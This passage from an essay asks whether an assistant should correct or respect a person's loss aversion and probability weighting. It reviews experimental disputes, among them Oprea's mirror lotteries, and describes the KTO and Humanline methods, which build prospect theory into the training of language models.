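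Other choices depend on probability weighting. Suppose Anna can avoid a 1% risk of losing 1,000 by accepting a sure loss of 15. With her usual weights she would pay up to 25.55, so she accepts. With the true probabilities she would pay only up to about 5.3, or 10 if the assistant also removes the curvature of v. Loss aversion cancels here because both options are losses, so knowing whether Anna endorses her loss aversion doesn't tell the assistant whether to pay the 15.

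Reference dependence is perhaps the hardest part to endorse as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that people would like their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve an inconsistency once they see it. That wish supports correcting people's choices, but the uncertainty supports Infante and colleagues' doubt that a definite preference lies underneath. Someone can also reject arbitrary reference points, such as those set by the wording of a question, and still care about losing a home they have lived in for years.

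Probability weighting may also reflect something the person values. If a 1% risk keeps Anna awake at night, the worry makes her worse off and belongs in her reward. But how much she worries depends on whether she knows about the risk and how long she has to wait for the outcome, and the weighting function w depends on neither. An analyst who wants to count worry should therefore measure it directly, because the fitted w may reflect much besides worry.

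### Whether people stand by these choices

Kőszegi and Rabin's argument is strongest if losses hurt as much as people's choices imply. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer et al., 2006) compared people's predicted and actual feelings in gambling tasks. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. The researchers attributed this to people underestimating how readily they will rationalise a loss and overestimating how much they will dwell on it.

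Such an error could reverse the advice. With eta at 1, refusing Anna's gamble is right only if L is above 3. If she predicts an L of 3.5 but would experience 2.5, the gamble is worth +12.5 to her and the assistant should accept it. But the losses in these experiments were small, and how people feel after losing a few dollars is weak evidence of how they would feel after losing a house. People may also want to avoid a loss for reasons other than how it will feel.

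Another test, with mixed results, is to explain an inconsistency and see whether people change their choices. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had people read arguments for and against the independence principle, which requires ignoring whatever two gambles have in common. Violations persisted afterward. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which principles they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider choices that broke those principles. Many wanted to follow the standard principles and revised their choices to fit.

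The difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed to a principle, which could have pressured them to comply, while Slovic and Tversky's had also read an argument for breaking it. Both studies bear mainly on probability weighting rather than loss aversion, since someone could accept the independence axiom and still weigh losses more heavily than gains.

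### Similar choices without any risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the patterns prospect theory describes also occur without risk. In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, a participant receives the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they receive the average of all 100. If 90 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake that costs the participant money.

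People nevertheless overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, as if they were weighting probabilities, although mirrors involve none. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing a complicated object, and that welfare analysis should ignore them. If that is right, the assistant should accept Anna's gamble.

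*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the similarity between valuations of lotteries and mirrors to confusion. About 75% of the participants answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror equaled its average payoff, while valuations of lotteries followed the pattern that prospect theory describes. Random answers can look like probability weighting, as the blog Data Colada explains. Someone who picks a random amount between $0 and $25 will usually value a 10% chance of $25 above its average of $2.50, and a 90% chance below its average of $22.50. In Oprea's data, 21% of people gave incoherent answers, such as valuing the 10% chance above the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

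The elicitation method may have caused even more confusion. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that 55% of subjects put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 boxes of $25. Subjects who avoided this kind of mistake valued mirrors much closer to the average payoff.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also objects to the use of medians. Even among people with no training errors, the mean valuations of mirrors depart from the average payoff as prospect theory predicts, and about three quarters of all deviations run in that direction. The median can hide a large minority who make systematic mistakes. But random answers affect the mean more than the median, so his reply does not rule out noise as the explanation.

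Wakker accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes its implications. He argues that similar patterns in choices without risk support Kahneman and Tversky's theory, because they based it on general features of perception, such as sensitivity to change. Wakker and Oprea both regard the patterns as errors, so their dispute doesn't affect what the assistant should do.

A newer study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to infer from the riskless mirror tasks that the distortion is an error. In its experiments, more than 4,000 people chose between pairs of options with and without risk. In the main experiment, participants also filled in a table of the chances and payments for each option, which showed whether they had understood it. People who understood that a task was riskless showed little of the pattern they showed under risk.

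The tables also allowed a direct test of whether misunderstanding causes the risky choices. When participants filled in the tables correctly, they chose a sure amount over a gamble 75% of the time, compared with 67% when they made mistakes. Maximising the expected payment would have meant choosing the sure amount 50% of the time. The reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with 3,000 and 4,000 was also larger with correct tables, at 15 percentage points compared with 8 for incorrect ones. Confusion about the options therefore doesn't explain these choices.

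The choices could still be mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where one option was objectively better, many people filled in the table correctly and still chose the worse option, so a correct table doesn't rule out an error. But Bernheim and colleagues argue that if someone understands all the consequences and still prefers the safe option, no further fact can prove their judgement wrong. Their main tasks had no negative payments, so the results provide little evidence about loss aversion, on which the advice to Anna depends.

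### Training language models to suit the distortion

Some machine-learning researchers build prospect theory into training instead of removing its effects. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on replies that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, needs pairs of replies with one marked as better.

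KTO compares the model in training with a fixed copy called the reference model. For each reply, let

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model),

and let z0 be the average of r over the replies that the model in training would produce. This average serves as the reference point. The value of a reply is

lambda_D × S(b × (r − z0)) if it is desirable

lambda_U × S(b × (z0 − r)) if it is undesirable,

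where S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and b sets how quickly the curve flattens. The loss, which training minimises, is the average of lambda_D or lambda_U minus this value. Training therefore makes desirable replies more probable and undesirable ones less so, with the strongest effect near the reference point.

The curve S replaces the power function v, which is numerically unstable in training. Like v, S flattens in both directions. If b is 1 and two desirable replies start at the reference point, raising r by 1 for both gives a total value of 1.46, while raising it by 2 for only one gives 1.38. The method thus favours moderate improvements in both replies over a large improvement in one.

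Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out much of prospect theory. They omit the probability weighting function w because people do not see the probabilities of a model's possible replies. By default they set lambda_D and lambda_U, the weights on desirable and undesirable replies, to 1, which means no loss aversion. For most benchmarks they recommend giving desirable replies equal or somewhat greater total weight than undesirable ones.

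One model trained with KTO nevertheless solved 53.5% of the problems in a mathematics test, against 40.0% when trained with DPO. Replacing the curve S with a straight line cut the score on a broader reasoning test from 52.6% to 6.1%. These results support using the curve for training, but they don't show that people value replies according to it, because both tests measure whether answers are correct.

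KTO also does not infer an undistorted reward. It assumes the curve v and trains the model to score well on it, whereas a reward learner uses an estimate of v to work back from choices to R. The quantity r measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, which may differ from how good a reply is for the reader. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may ignore difficult examples it would need to recover the true reward.

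They also prove that comparisons alone don't determine the values their theory assigns. Adding the same number to the reward of every reply to a question leaves the preferred reply unchanged, but it changes how large a gain or loss each reply seems if the reference point stays fixed. The zero of the reward scale poses the same difficulty for gambles.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), the successor to KTO, adds probability weighting. It assumes that people overestimate how often a model produces extremely good or bad replies, and approximates this perception by limiting how much any token (a word or part of a word) can influence training. For each token, it divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under the reference model, and limits this ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.5. It also regularly updates the reference model to a recent version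 of the model in training.

With these changes, models trained on a fixed set of replies followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh replies, which had previously done 1.3 to 1.6 times better. Training was also more than six times faster with one of the objectives. But most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the method also worked for mathematics, where a program checks the answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that people perceive a model's replies in this way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the shape of w from gambles on money without measuring it for text. Even if w were accurate, we still wouldn't know whether people want a model to cater to it.
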